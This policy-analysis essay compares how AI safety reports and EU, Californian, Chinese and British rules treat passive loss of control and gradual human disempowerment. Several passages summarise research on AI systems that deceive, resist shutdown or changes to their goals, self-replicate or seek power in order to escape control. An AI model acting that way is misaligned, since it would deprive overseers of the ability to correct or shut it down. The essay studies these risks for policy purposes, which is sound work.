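The International AI Safety Report gives passive scenarios a single paragraph and devotes most of its remaining discussion of loss of control to active ones. It considers whether future AI systems will be capable of undermining human control and whether they would use those capabilities. It concludes that the systems of the time could not undermine human control. This finding is no reassurance about passive loss of control, because people can willingly hand over decisions to systems that lack deception, self-replication and the other capabilities the report examines.

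The International AI Safety Report says that passive scenarios have received "particularly limited study" and that researchers have only broadly outlined how active or passive loss of control could lead to catastrophe. According to the report, some experts take seriously outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. "Marginalisation" is its closest term to "disempowerment". The report does not assume that every loss of control ends badly, and it notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

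### A malfunction in which nothing breaks

The International AI Safety Report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places loss of control under malfunctions, next to unreliable output and bias. This is reasonable for an AI system that develops a goal its makers did not intend, but odd for passive loss of control, in which every system may do what its operator bought it to do.

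Passive loss of control fits the report's description of systemic risks at least as well. These are broader societal risks from AI deployment that go beyond the capabilities of individual models, though the report notes that the EU's AI Act uses the term differently. The category covers labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. A race between companies to delegate decisions to AI seems to belong on that list.

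Treating active and passive loss of control together is defensible, because both lead to a similar result, in which AI systems run without effective human control, and policymakers can compare them more easily in one place. But this arrangement puts delegation and the displacement of workers in different parts of the report. Readers can study how people stop making decisions in one part and how they stop being needed as workers in another, without seeing the connection on which Kulveit and colleagues build their argument, that the same AI systems might cause both.

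### Why the report is not a translation of the paper

The International AI Safety Report gives 5 December 2024 as the end of its writing period, and Kulveit and colleagues published the following month, so the Report could not have drawn on their published paper. The main ideas (growing delegation, competitive incentives, automation bias and the difficulty of taking back control) had also appeared in the British discussion paper fifteen months earlier.

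The two groups were close and may still have exchanged drafts or ideas. Bengio and the report's scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, worked at Mila, a Canadian AI institute, as did one of the paper's authors, David Krueger. Another author, Nora Ammann, worked at the British research agency ARIA, as did one of the report's senior advisers. But neither document mentions borrowing from the other, and the works both groups had read explain the resemblance well enough.

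The UK government paper warns that AI may steer society against its long-term interests, and a footnote to this warning cites two essays, *What Failure Looks Like* by Paul Christiano and *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* by Andrew Critch. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was also on the paper's review panel. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2019 text by Christiano, very probably the same essay, when they write that AI labour may be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". This closely resembles the phrase "too opaque, complex, or fast" in the International AI Safety Report. Both texts appeared in January 2025, and the resemblance is more likely to come from a shared older source than from copying.

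Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and senior adviser to the report, is another probable link. One source the report cites for its account of passive loss of control is also its source for Russell's line about a coffee-fetching machine, "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". That source is most likely his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Kulveit and colleagues also cite a 2019 work by Russell, for the claim that AI may pursue harmful incentives more effectively than people do.

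### Losing control of AI and losing influence over society

In the report, passive loss of control means a loss of control over AI systems, while gradual disempowerment in the paper means a loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state. Either can happen without the other.

If a port replaced all its dockworkers with robots, and human managers carefully checked what the robots did, nobody would have lost control of an AI system, but the dockworkers could no longer strike. If most employers did the same, working people would lose much of their leverage even with perfect oversight. Suppose instead that an electricity network depended on AI to balance supply and demand faster than any engineer could follow, so that switching the AI off would cause blackouts. The engineers would have passively lost control, but the country's people would still work, pay taxes and vote, and they could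 use that influence to have the network rebuilt.

The table applies the five elements of gradual disempowerment to the British discussion paper and to the report's account of passive loss of control.

| Element | UK discussion paper (2023) | Passive loss of control (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Collective loss | Yes: society moves against its long-term interests | Partly: nobody controls the AI systems |
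| Displaced participation | Partly: decisions, but not labour | Partly: decisions, but not labour |
| Systems reinforce one another | No | No |
| Irreversible loss | Largely: human control becomes ever harder to restore | Largely: no clear path to regaining control |
| Aligning single systems is not enough | No: the systems are misaligned | Partly: the systems need not be misaligned |

The report leaves economic leverage out of its account of passive loss of control, though its section on labour markets comes close to the subject. That section cites some researchers who believe that sufficiently capable AI could leave little work available, a claim the report calls controversial. It also says that labour's share of global income fell by about six percentage points between 1980 and 2022, and predicts that automation will shift more income to the owners of capital. It cites evidence that people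 who lose their jobs earn less for years and have a higher risk of death. The section is concerned with hardship and inequality, and does not consider whether people without work would also lose their leverage over employers and governments.

Kulveit and colleagues draw a different conclusion from similar statistics. They note that US workers have received around 60% of national output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70% of that output. People's work and purchases therefore determine most of what the economy produces. If wages collapse, people lose this influence along with their income.

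Culture receives even less attention. The International AI Safety Report covers manipulation of public opinion under malicious use, where someone intends to deceive. The British discussion paper has better material. It cites an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one opinion, and were considerably more likely to agree with that opinion in a later survey. The paper presents this as an early sign of abilities that AI systems might use to gain influence. The effect would matter for gradual disempowerment even if no AI system sought influence, because machines would be shaping opinions that people used to form among themselves.

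Neither official text explains how a loss in one part of society causes losses elsewhere. The UK government paper concludes that AI risks can "interact with and amplify each other", but it doesn't explain how this would happen across the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues give the historical example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its economic power to influence both government policy and public attitudes. The report's account of passive loss of control contains no similar example.

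The report comes closer to gradual disempowerment in how it treats alignment, because its definition of passive loss of control does not mention faulty goals and so could include well-aligned systems. But when the report discusses what governments would have to do about loss of control, it calls for work on technical safety problems and for better evaluation and governance. Evaluation is much more useful for finding out whether a model deceives its testers than for finding out whether a ministry could still do its work without the model.

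### How later writers use the distinction

Officials and researchers have since paid most attention to active loss of control. In an October 2025 speech, Sir Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, spoke of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library treats the speech as a warning about loss of control, and the quoted words describe the active kind. The next edition of the International AI Safety Report, in February 2026, narrowed its discussion to active scenarios.

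*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) shows what can follow from this choice. In it, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered it fully, and had findings likely to hold outside the laboratory. The team judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

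Uuk and colleagues repeat the report's distinction between active and passive loss of control, but study only unintentional active loss involving power-seeking AI. They list the exclusion of passive and delegated pathways as a limitation. The "weakly plausible" verdict therefore doesn't apply to passive loss of control. None of the eight properties would show how many decisions a government had delegated, or whether it could take them back.

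They justify their focus by arguing that a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that behaves unpredictably. This is convincing as a comparison between two AI systems, but the comparison that matters for gradual disempowerment is between a resisting system and an economy that can no longer run without AI. The argument does not settle which of those is harder to recover from.

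Uuk and colleagues also define loss of control from the developer's point of view, as what happens when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. By that definition, a company could remain in full control of its AI even if it sold it to every employer, newspaper and ministry in a country and the people there lost their influence over those institutions.

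## Systemic risk and loss of control in European, Californian and Chinese rules, 2024–2026

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind well-known chatbots, to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from those models. These provisions create no duty to address a danger that falls outside the legal definition of systemic risk, however serious it may be. They would therefore cover a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state only if it fit that definition. California's and China's rules raise a similar problem, though they rely more on the terms "loss of control" and "dependence".

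### The AI Act's definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines systemic risk as a risk that meets several conditions at once.

The broadest condition concerns who or what is affected. The definition covers effects on people's health, safety and fundamental rights, on public security, and on "the society as a whole". The effects need only be "reasonably foreseeable", so the condition can be met before any harm occurs. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds an expressly incomplete list of examples, including effects on democratic processes and economic security (European Commission, *Recital 110*). A society's loss of influence over its own institutions could meet this condition fairly easily.

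The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but does not define "harm". If people could no longer feed themselves, that would plainly be harm, but if they grew richer while losing their say over employers and governments, a lawyer would have to argue that losing influence is harmful in itself, perhaps by citing the recital's reference to democratic processes.

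The risk must also have a significant impact on the "Union market". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise this condition because discrimination or damage to public debate may not show up clearly in market terms. They prefer to read "market" broadly, as a space that EU law has built partly on fundamental rights. The economic side of gradual disempowerment would meet the condition on either reading, since replacing most paid labour would change any market, but machines taking over a society's culture might meet it only on the broad reading.

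Another condition is that the risk can spread "at scale across the value chain", which means from a model into the products and services that other companies build with it. A language model's bias, for example, can reappear in recruitment and loan software. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different kind of spread, in which companies use the profits of automation to lobby for laws that favour more automation. This lobbying is not part of any product built on the model. Recital 110 mentions chain reactions, but only those set off by "a particular event", and a gradual process may have no such event.

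The hardest condition is that the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of the amount of computation. Hacker and colleagues consider three ways to read "specific to":

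- On the strictest reading, the kind of danger must exist only in the most advanced models. Hardly anything would qualify, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- On the loosest reading, the danger must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too. Generating text would be enough, and a great many large-scale harms would qualify.
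- On the reading in between, the danger must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in the rest.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the loosest reading but conclude that the intermediate one prevails. Risk under the Act is a matter of degree, Recital 110 states that systemic risks increase with capabilities, and the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models.

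Gradual disempowerment might satisfy the in-between reading for a while. Suppose older models can do 30% of a country's office work and the newest can do 70%. The newest models then make it much easier to replace office workers, and that added danger is specific to them. Two years later, cheap, ordinary models can also do 70%. More employers can afford them, so the danger to workers' influence has probably grown, but it is no longer specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem": a model can lose its classification when better ones appear, though its risks haven't changed. The problem especially affects processes driven by wide adoption, because adoption tends to be widest once a technology is no longer new.

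The Act allows a model's reach to count to some extent, as well as its capabilities. Recital 111 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*) starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but it also mentions models with a significant impact on the market because of their reach. The Commission can designate a model whose training computation is below the threshold, but it would still have to show a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65).

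### Two nearly opposite meanings of "systemic"

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 uses "systemic risk" for societal risks that go beyond the capabilities of individual models, whereas the AI Act ties the term to those capabilities. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon is therefore a central case of systemic risk under the Act, but falls under malicious use in the report. Labour market disruption is a central case in the report and at best a doubtful one under the Act. A minister who read in both documents that "systemic risks" were being assessed could easily assume that someone was assessing the labour market.

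Both texts use "systemic risk" differently from finance, where the phrase first became a regulatory term. Hacker and colleagues quote a standard definition by Kaufman and Scott, "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". They argue that decades of work on finance locate systemic risk in the interactions between institutions, and that the AI Act ignores this work by looking for the risk in the properties of single models. But the financial meaning would not capture gradual disempowerment either, because it requires a breakdown, and an economy that had stopped depending on people might run very smoothly.

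Yoshua Bengio chaired both the International AI Safety Report and one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI models, but the two documents use "systemic risk" differently, for a legal reason. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) takes its terms from the AI Act unless the Code indicates otherwise, and the Act had already defined "systemic risk".

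### From six kinds of risk to four

The Code of Practice gives companies a detailed, voluntary way to meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission in several rounds between November 2024 and July 2025, with comments from hundreds of people in industry, universities and civil society.

According to the law firm Akin's summary, *EU AI Act in Action*, the first draft identified six types of systemic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; the inability to control powerful autonomous models; the automated use of AI for research and development; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. The list omits economic disruption and concentrated power, and it covers loss of human oversight only as the inability to control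 a powerful model.

The drafters received 354 responses to a survey on that version. They wrote the second draft on the assumption that only a small number of companies and models would fall under the systemic-risk rules, and warned that they might have to change the text significantly if the assumption proved wrong. Such a narrow scope is much better suited to a danger that a few laboratories can create and prevent than to one that arises from thousands of ordinary deployments.

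The third draft, in March 2025, moved fundamental rights out of the core list. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin calls their new category "only if you find it", meaning that a provider has to address such a risk only if it identifies it in its own model. According to the firm, the drafters reasoned that companies building products on a model should take responsibility for what those products do, because customers use general-purpose AI in many ways that its developers do not directly know about.

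That reason was about fundamental rights, but it applies at least as strongly to gradual disempowerment. A model's developer does not know how many clerks a ministry has let go, and the company that sold the ministry its software knows only about that ministry. Moving responsibility downstream works when someone there can see the harm, but no single employer, newspaper or public body can see a loss spread across all of them.

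The European Commission's final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires every signatory to address four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The other subjects from the first draft appear in the final Code's appendices.

| Subject | First draft's six types | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
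| Loss of control over models | Included | Specified risk |
| AI used for research and development | Included | Possible source of risk; the definition of loss of control also mentions AI that creates or improves AI |
| Large-scale discrimination | Included | Example to consider |
| Loss of human oversight | Not a separate type | "Level of human oversight" is a possible source of risk |
| Economic disruption | Not included | "Economic security" is an example to consider |
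| Concentrated power | Not included | Example to consider |

So the final text mentioned economic security and concentrated power but left them off the most important list, the four specified risks. The drafters' reported reason does not explain why they chose those four over these two. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension in the negotiations over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers, including existential ones, or to give equal weight to harms such as violations of fundamental rights, which may already be occurring but make a provider's costs harder to predict. Gradual disempowerment did not fit clearly on either side of that dispute, because it combines an extreme outcome with a diffuse mechanism.

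*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) offered a broader list. The team screened 1,781 documents, selected 86 and sorted the dangers they discussed into 13 categories, including concentrated power, economic disruption and "irreversible change" to social structures, cultural norms and human relationships. One of the reviewed works warned of companies run largely by AI that compete with one another beyond human control. The taxonomy started from the AI Act's definition but shortened it to "large-scale societal risks", omitting the condition that a risk must be specific to the most advanced models. It recorded what academics had written without judging whether the dangers were plausible. It shows that the subject was in the literature by November 2024, but that including it required a looser definition than the Act's.

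### What a provider has to do

A company that signs the Code must treat the four specified risks as systemic for every model the Code covers. To identify any others, it lists candidates from five broad types (risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), drawing on the appendix's examples, such as economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. It then analyses each candidate and keeps those that meet the conditions in Article 3(65), including the one about high-impact capabilities.

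After that the duties are much the same. For each risk it has identified, the company must:

- write scenarios of how the risk could come about;
- gather evidence, including evidence that isn't about its own model, and test the model;
- estimate the probability and severity of harm;
- set criteria for what is acceptable, and go ahead only if the model meets them;
- report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and keep monitoring the model after release.

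If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding, and where necessary restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that concluded its model was causing a dangerous concentration of power would therefore have strong duties. The weak point is that the company itself first decides whether the risk exists, and finding that it does is expensive.

Several passages in the Code would help an official who wanted a company to take gradual disempowerment seriously. The recitals endorse a precautionary approach where scientific data are incomplete, and state that companies should take account of how fast adoption is growing. The characteristics that count towards a risk being systemic include compounding with other risks and being hard or impossible to reverse. Companies must define measurable tiers of model capability for the four specified risks, but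 for other risks they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A company could, for example, track how many public bodies would have to close if they lost access to the model, which would measure dependence better than a test of the model's abilities.

But most of the safeguards the Code suggests act on the model or on access to it. They include filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests and releasing it in stages. The Code also suggests tools that help others reduce the risks, and techniques, such as incident monitoring, that make it safer for many AI agents to operate together. None of these measures is likely to restore dismissed workers' bargaining power. A company could do more about displacement by making the model less useful or less widely available, but it has a strong incentive not to while its competitors stay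 in the market.

### Losing control of "a model"

The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible causes includes misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking.

Nearly all of these causes belong to active loss of control, but they are only examples, and the main clause does not mention hostile or disobedient behaviour. If a health service relied on a model so heavily that switching it off would cause deaths, one could argue that people had lost the ability to shut it down "reliably". This would be passive loss of control, which comes from delegation.

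The argument is possible but strained. The Code is addressed to the company that owns the model, which could still switch it off in a minute. Even if the AI Office accepted the argument, the company would measure the risk with tiers based on the model's capabilities, none of which would measure how many hospitals had stopped training people to work without it. The wording also covers only control over the model, so it would not apply if an electorate lost control of its government while every model in the country followed instructions.

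Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the Code's definition of loss of control with others and found no agreement. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control, whereas the Code does not imply that the loss is irreversible. The Code therefore covers milder cases and gives regulators an earlier reason to intervene, but its definition leaves out irreversibility, one of the features that make gradual disempowerment so serious.

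Their own taxonomy is an example of how work meant for policymakers leaves the subject out. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on a graph of severity and persistence, with economic impact as a proxy, but excluded human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". That was reasonable for a team that wanted concrete scenarios. Economic impact would in any case be a misleading proxy for gradual disempowerment, which could begin with a long period of rapid growth.

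### California: loss of control as an incident

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of the largest AI models. As Stix and colleagues note, it includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should identify, respond to and report. Under the statute, loss of control qualifies only when it causes death or bodily injury. Large developers must also publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", which the statute limits to the risk of a single incident contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

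The single-incident rule is practical because a developer can tell whether an incident has happened, a state office can receive a report about it, and a court can decide whether the report was late. But because the rule requires a distinct incident, it cannot cover gradual disempowerment. If AI took over a state agency's work across ten years, no single day could be given as the date of the incident, and probably no one would be injured. A federal bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues also discuss, has a wider definition that does not require an injury. It lists systems that break their operators' rules, pursue unintended goals or resist shutdown, so it would still exclude a system that worked as intended.

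### China: dependence and human control

A national standards committee published China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025 as non-binding guidance. It covers more than the Californian statute. The framework calls for humans to keep ultimate control of AI and warns that AI might escape that control. It also has a category for risks from the use of AI in society, including emotional dependence on human-like systems and effects on employment.

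The framework covers both displaced workers and human control, as the International AI Safety Report of 2025 also did, but it does not connect them. It treats employment as a matter of social stability and adjustment, and control as a matter of what AI systems might do. Kulveit and colleagues treat the two as one subject because, in their view, work gives people leverage. A Chinese regulator would also find their argument about the state awkward to adopt, since it assumes that citizens should be able to put pressure on their government.

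China's rules on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, are binding and much narrower. They cover products that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, such as AI companions. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued for comment in December 2025 barred providers from designing services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. It required them to look for signs of dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. It also required a human employee to take over the conversation if a user talked of suicide.

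"Dependence" here refers to one user's dependence, not a society's dependence on AI. "Human control" refers to a person stepping into one conversation, not a society's control over its institutions. But the ban on designing a service to replace social interaction is unusual among official rules because it protects a human role outside work and government. Companionship is one of the functions in which Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to compete with people. The ban has a limited effect on that competition because it concerns what a company sets out to do. A companion designed to be pleasant might never breach it, even if people came to prefer it to their friends.

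### Who is responsible for a harm that no one causes alone?

There is a good legal reason for these texts to focus on a model, an incident or a service. A legal duty has to fall on someone, and that party has to be able to tell what it must prevent. Gradual disempowerment could result from many lawful sales of useful products, and no single seller or buyer would then have caused it.

In a hypothetical country, five companies supply equal shares of the AI that employers use to replace a million workers. If one company withdrew its model, most of its customers would switch to the other four, and employers would still replace 990,000 workers. Each company could therefore truthfully report that withdrawing its model would save 10,000 jobs. The five reports would account for 50,000 jobs in total, and no assessment would cover the other 950,000.

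The AI Act recognises harm to groups but ties it to a wrongdoer. Its definition of a "widespread infringement" refers to the "collective interests of individuals" in several member states, but requires an act or omission that breaks EU law. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads to an outcome such as a death, a violation of rights or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Replacing employees with AI that worked well would not meet either definition.

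Safety engineers have run into a similar limit. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from aviation and other safety-critical industries that looks for danger in the interactions between parts as well as in broken parts. It stresses that a hazard might arise even if every AI system works exactly as its training intended, which is close to the claim that aligning single systems is not enough. But the analysis starts from a controller who is supposed to keep a process within safe limits. It leaves to future work systems in which "no single controller exists", a description that fits an economy.

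The legal objection is weaker than it looks, because it treats all duties like liability for damage. A court must trace a harm to a defendant before ordering compensation, but a duty to assess a risk requires much less proof. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on civic discourse and elections, among other things, even if nobody can show that they changed a particular election. Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act handles systemic risk better than the AI Act because it doesn't limit the concept to the most advanced platforms or require an effect on the market. In the hypothetical case, a regulator could require each of the five companies to report its share of the total, 200,000 jobs, and the reports together would account for the full total.

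The objection becomes somewhat more convincing again once the assessment is finished. A platform that finds it is damaging public debate can change how it recommends posts, but a model provider that finds it is helping to make workers dispensable has no comparable setting to change, because it does not decide whom its customers employ. Legislatures and tax authorities could act, as perhaps could a supervisor that monitors the whole economy the way central banks monitor the financial system. They would use the companies' assessments mainly as information.

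A democratic objection supports the same conclusion. Hacker and colleagues cite the legal scholar Palumbo, who worries about how much political discretion vague systemic-risk rules delegate, and to whom. A society's choice about how much of its work and decision-making to keep in human hands is a political question of this kind. If the law left that choice to AI companies and a supervisory office, it would take it away from most of the people whose influence is at stake.

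Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the rules on which companies have duties. The law could then recognise that a danger can arise from many ordinary models, or from AI built into courts, police forces and banks, while still placing the heaviest duties on a few large providers. This would help with only part of the problem, because most of the examples behind the proposal are failures of some kind, such as biased outputs, false information and several models going wrong together. A further step would be needed to cover institutions that work well without people.

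### Scores on the five elements

"Partly" means the same as in the earlier tables. The scores cover the provisions discussed above, and those for the interaction rules are based on the December 2025 draft.

| Text | Collective loss | Displaced participation | Systems reinforce one another | Irreversible loss | Aligning single systems is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: Article 3(65) and Recital 110 | Partly | No | No | No | No |
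| Code of Practice (final) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | No | No |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| China's interaction rules (draft) | No | Partly | No | No | No |

The five partial scores in the Code's row overstate how closely it matches the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because they come from separate lists in the appendices. Concentration of power and democratic processes appear among the examples, human oversight among the sources of risk, and compounding and irreversibility among the contributing characteristics. A company could combine these into something close to the paper's argument, but the Code does not require it to, and none of the four specified risks combines them. The paper had been public for about six months when the Code appeared, but all of the Code's relevant terms have older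 or more general uses, so the overlap is not evidence of adoption.

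## Societal resilience in British and international documents, 2024–2026

The European, Californian and Chinese rules deal mostly with what companies do about their own models and services. British officials and the second International AI Safety Report also discuss "societal resilience", meaning how well a society can cope once AI is in use everywhere. The term draws attention to institutions, where Kulveit and colleagues also locate the danger of gradual disempowerment.

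Resilience usually assumes that a shock disrupts a system's normal state and that the system then returns to that state or adapts, as when a hospital runs on its generator after a storm until mains power comes back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines societal resilience as how well a society's systems can "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to shocks and harms". "Harms" can include slower damage, but most of the report's examples are sudden. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which proposes a way to measure resilience to advanced AI, quotes an older definition about communities that cope with "external stresses and disturbances". Gradual disempowerment would instead come from ordinary decisions inside the companies, ministries and media organisations that resilience measures are meant to protect.

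### Adapting to AI that has already spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controls on what developers build and release need a complement, because they weaken as training gets cheaper. It cites an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If very many organisations can build a risky model, a government can hardly supervise them all. The paper therefore recommends adaptation, which means changing the rest of society so that a capability does less harm once people have it.

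They sort adaptive measures by the point at which each one interrupts the harm. If a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick staff into giving away secrets, a company can:

- make staff contact details hard to find, so that the criminal sends fewer emails (avoidance);
- train staff to recognise the emails, so that fewer attempts succeed (defence);
- keep some false documents on its servers, so that stolen files are worth less (remedy).

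"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" includes three worked examples. One of them, loss of control to AI decision-makers, comes close to gradual disempowerment, eight months before the paper of that name. Nobody in the example intends any harm. Institutions come to rely on AI systems through simple cost-benefit calculations, because the systems seem more efficient than people, and the systems might eventually replace board members, policymakers and military commanders. The reliance can also compound, because institutions start to need AI auditors when AI produces work that people can no longer check. Eventually AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale, and no human can oversee them effectively.

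The example and Kulveit and colleagues' argument differ in what they count as damage. Bernardi and colleagues mention bad decisions and "human enfeeblement", and they think misaligned AI decision-makers could cause an existential catastrophe. They do not discuss the leverage people have because institutions need them. In a footnote, they observe that people who lose their jobs to AI could end up better off, "at least financially", if their compensation exceeds their old income. Their framework would count that as a successful remedy, but Kulveit and colleagues would call it relative disempowerment, because the money replaces the wage but not the ability to withhold work.

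Some of the proposed measures are similarly limited to AI systems that are unproven or harmful. Regulators could restrict automated decisions in some high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines. But the restriction would end just when replacing people became most attractive. Government agencies could also remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical positions, which Bernardi and colleagues compare to antitrust enforcement, but this would leave well-performing ones in place. They offer these measures to illustrate the framework and do not claim that the danger is likely or that the measures would work.

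Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt, while acknowledging that the word has other meanings. A resilient society repeatedly assesses risks, evaluates possible responses, carries some of them out and measures the results. This definition doesn't require a shock, so it suits a slow process better than the 2026 report's definition does. But voters, officials and researchers have to run this cycle, and gradual disempowerment would take away their ability to change what institutions do. It would therefore be a loss of resilience as well as a hazard.

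### What the AI Security Institute studies

The AI Security Institute is a British government research body set up in November 2023. Its grants programme was first announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the month in which Bernardi and colleagues published their paper. The Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* says the programme aims to increase societal resilience to AI-related risks, and announces 20 projects with grants of up to £200,000 each. Bernardi and colleagues' paper may have influenced the Institute's later work, since both concentrate on how people use AI, but the Institute does not cite it when describing its work on societal resilience. The phrase was also in wider use. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund for public education and for research on marking AI-generated media.

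Societal resilience became a research area of its own in 2025, in an agenda that the trade body techUK (2025) described on 6 May. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* defines it, rather oddly, as a set of risks instead of an ability to withstand them. These are the risks that will emerge as advanced AI systems spread widely and "interact with economic and societal structures". The agenda gives six examples:

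- widespread human overreliance on AI;
- instability in markets or communications when many AI agents interact;
- harm to health or security from unreliable output;
- threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market;
- risks to critical national infrastructure that has AI in its core systems;
- the effects of AI-generated content on a mass scale.

The Institute commits to tracking how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI, through statistics, interviews, case studies and field observation. It plans to then develop mitigations with experts inside and outside government. The tracking could be very useful for detecting gradual disempowerment, because testing a model cannot show which tasks ministries and banks no longer give to people.

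The team's priorities focus on failures. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists four: critical overreliance, emotional dependence on AI, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. It defines critical overreliance as depending on AI for decisions about such things as energy grids and telecommunications, and the team's concern is that this could lead to "accidents or widespread system failures". A grid that ran perfectly without human judgement would not be a problem under this description. The team is also interested in monitoring the labour market and the information ecosystem, but these are not among the four priorities.

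The team chose risks that current or near-term AI makes possible, that could cause serious harm, and that the team can feasibly track and mitigate. These criteria are sensible for a research team with limited means. Gradual disempowerment would be hard to track and mitigate, because it would be spread thinly across every institution and has no agreed measure.

Neither the agenda's account of societal resilience nor the team's own page uses the phrase "gradual disempowerment" or describes humanity losing influence over its institutions. The AI Security Institute's research area called "Human Influence" covers AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues use "human influence" for people's power over the economy, culture and states. The agenda's account of this area starts from people delegating more decisions to AI, but then turns to the danger that AI systems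 will steer people's behaviour, which could erode "individual autonomy" and, at scale, cause social instability. In a shorter summary of its work, the Institute again refers to individual autonomy under "Human Influence", and under societal resilience asks how to make society more resilient as critical sectors adopt AI.

### Resist, absorb, recover and adapt

Bengio and colleagues treat societal resilience as an extra layer of defence for when a model's safeguards fail or when risks arise from AI's interaction with society. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a set of research priorities for AI safety, likewise puts "societal resilience research" in its chapter on control, alongside the monitoring of AI systems.

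The 2026 report groups resilience measures by four functions. A hospital preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks could take one measure of each kind:

- **Resist:** it requires a second proof of identity at login, so that attackers break in less often.
- **Absorb:** it isolates infected computers while backup systems keep critical services running.
- **Recover:** it rebuilds its systems from copies stored offline, without paying a ransom.
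- **Adapt:** it reports the incident to a qualified body, so that defences improve.

The report's table of such measures has rows for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, synthetic media together with manipulation, and cross-cutting measures that may suit many risks. It has no row for loss of collective influence, passive loss of control (which the glossary still defines), or the risks to human autonomy that the report discusses in another chapter.

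A likely reason for this is that the table borrows its examples from older, non-AI risks. Governments have long experience with epidemics and computer intrusions, but no comparable set of measures for institutions that stop needing people. The report's writing group probably knew the argument, since it included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Tom Davidson, one of the paper's critics.

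Bengio and colleagues also apply the four functions to the labour market, outside the table. Authorities could monitor skills to identify occupations at risk (resist), provide unemployment insurance (absorb), retrain workers (recover) and offer lifelong learning (adapt). Even the adaptation measure is meant to change workers rather than the institutions that employ them. Like the OECD's advice on labour, the four measures are based on the assumption that displaced workers will find other jobs.

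The cross-cutting row does give people a role when AI fails. It lists human-in-the-loop design as a way to absorb shocks by keeping critical functions going after an attack, an error or unexpected behaviour. This makes the human a backup, a weaker position than being someone whose judgement the institution needs every day.

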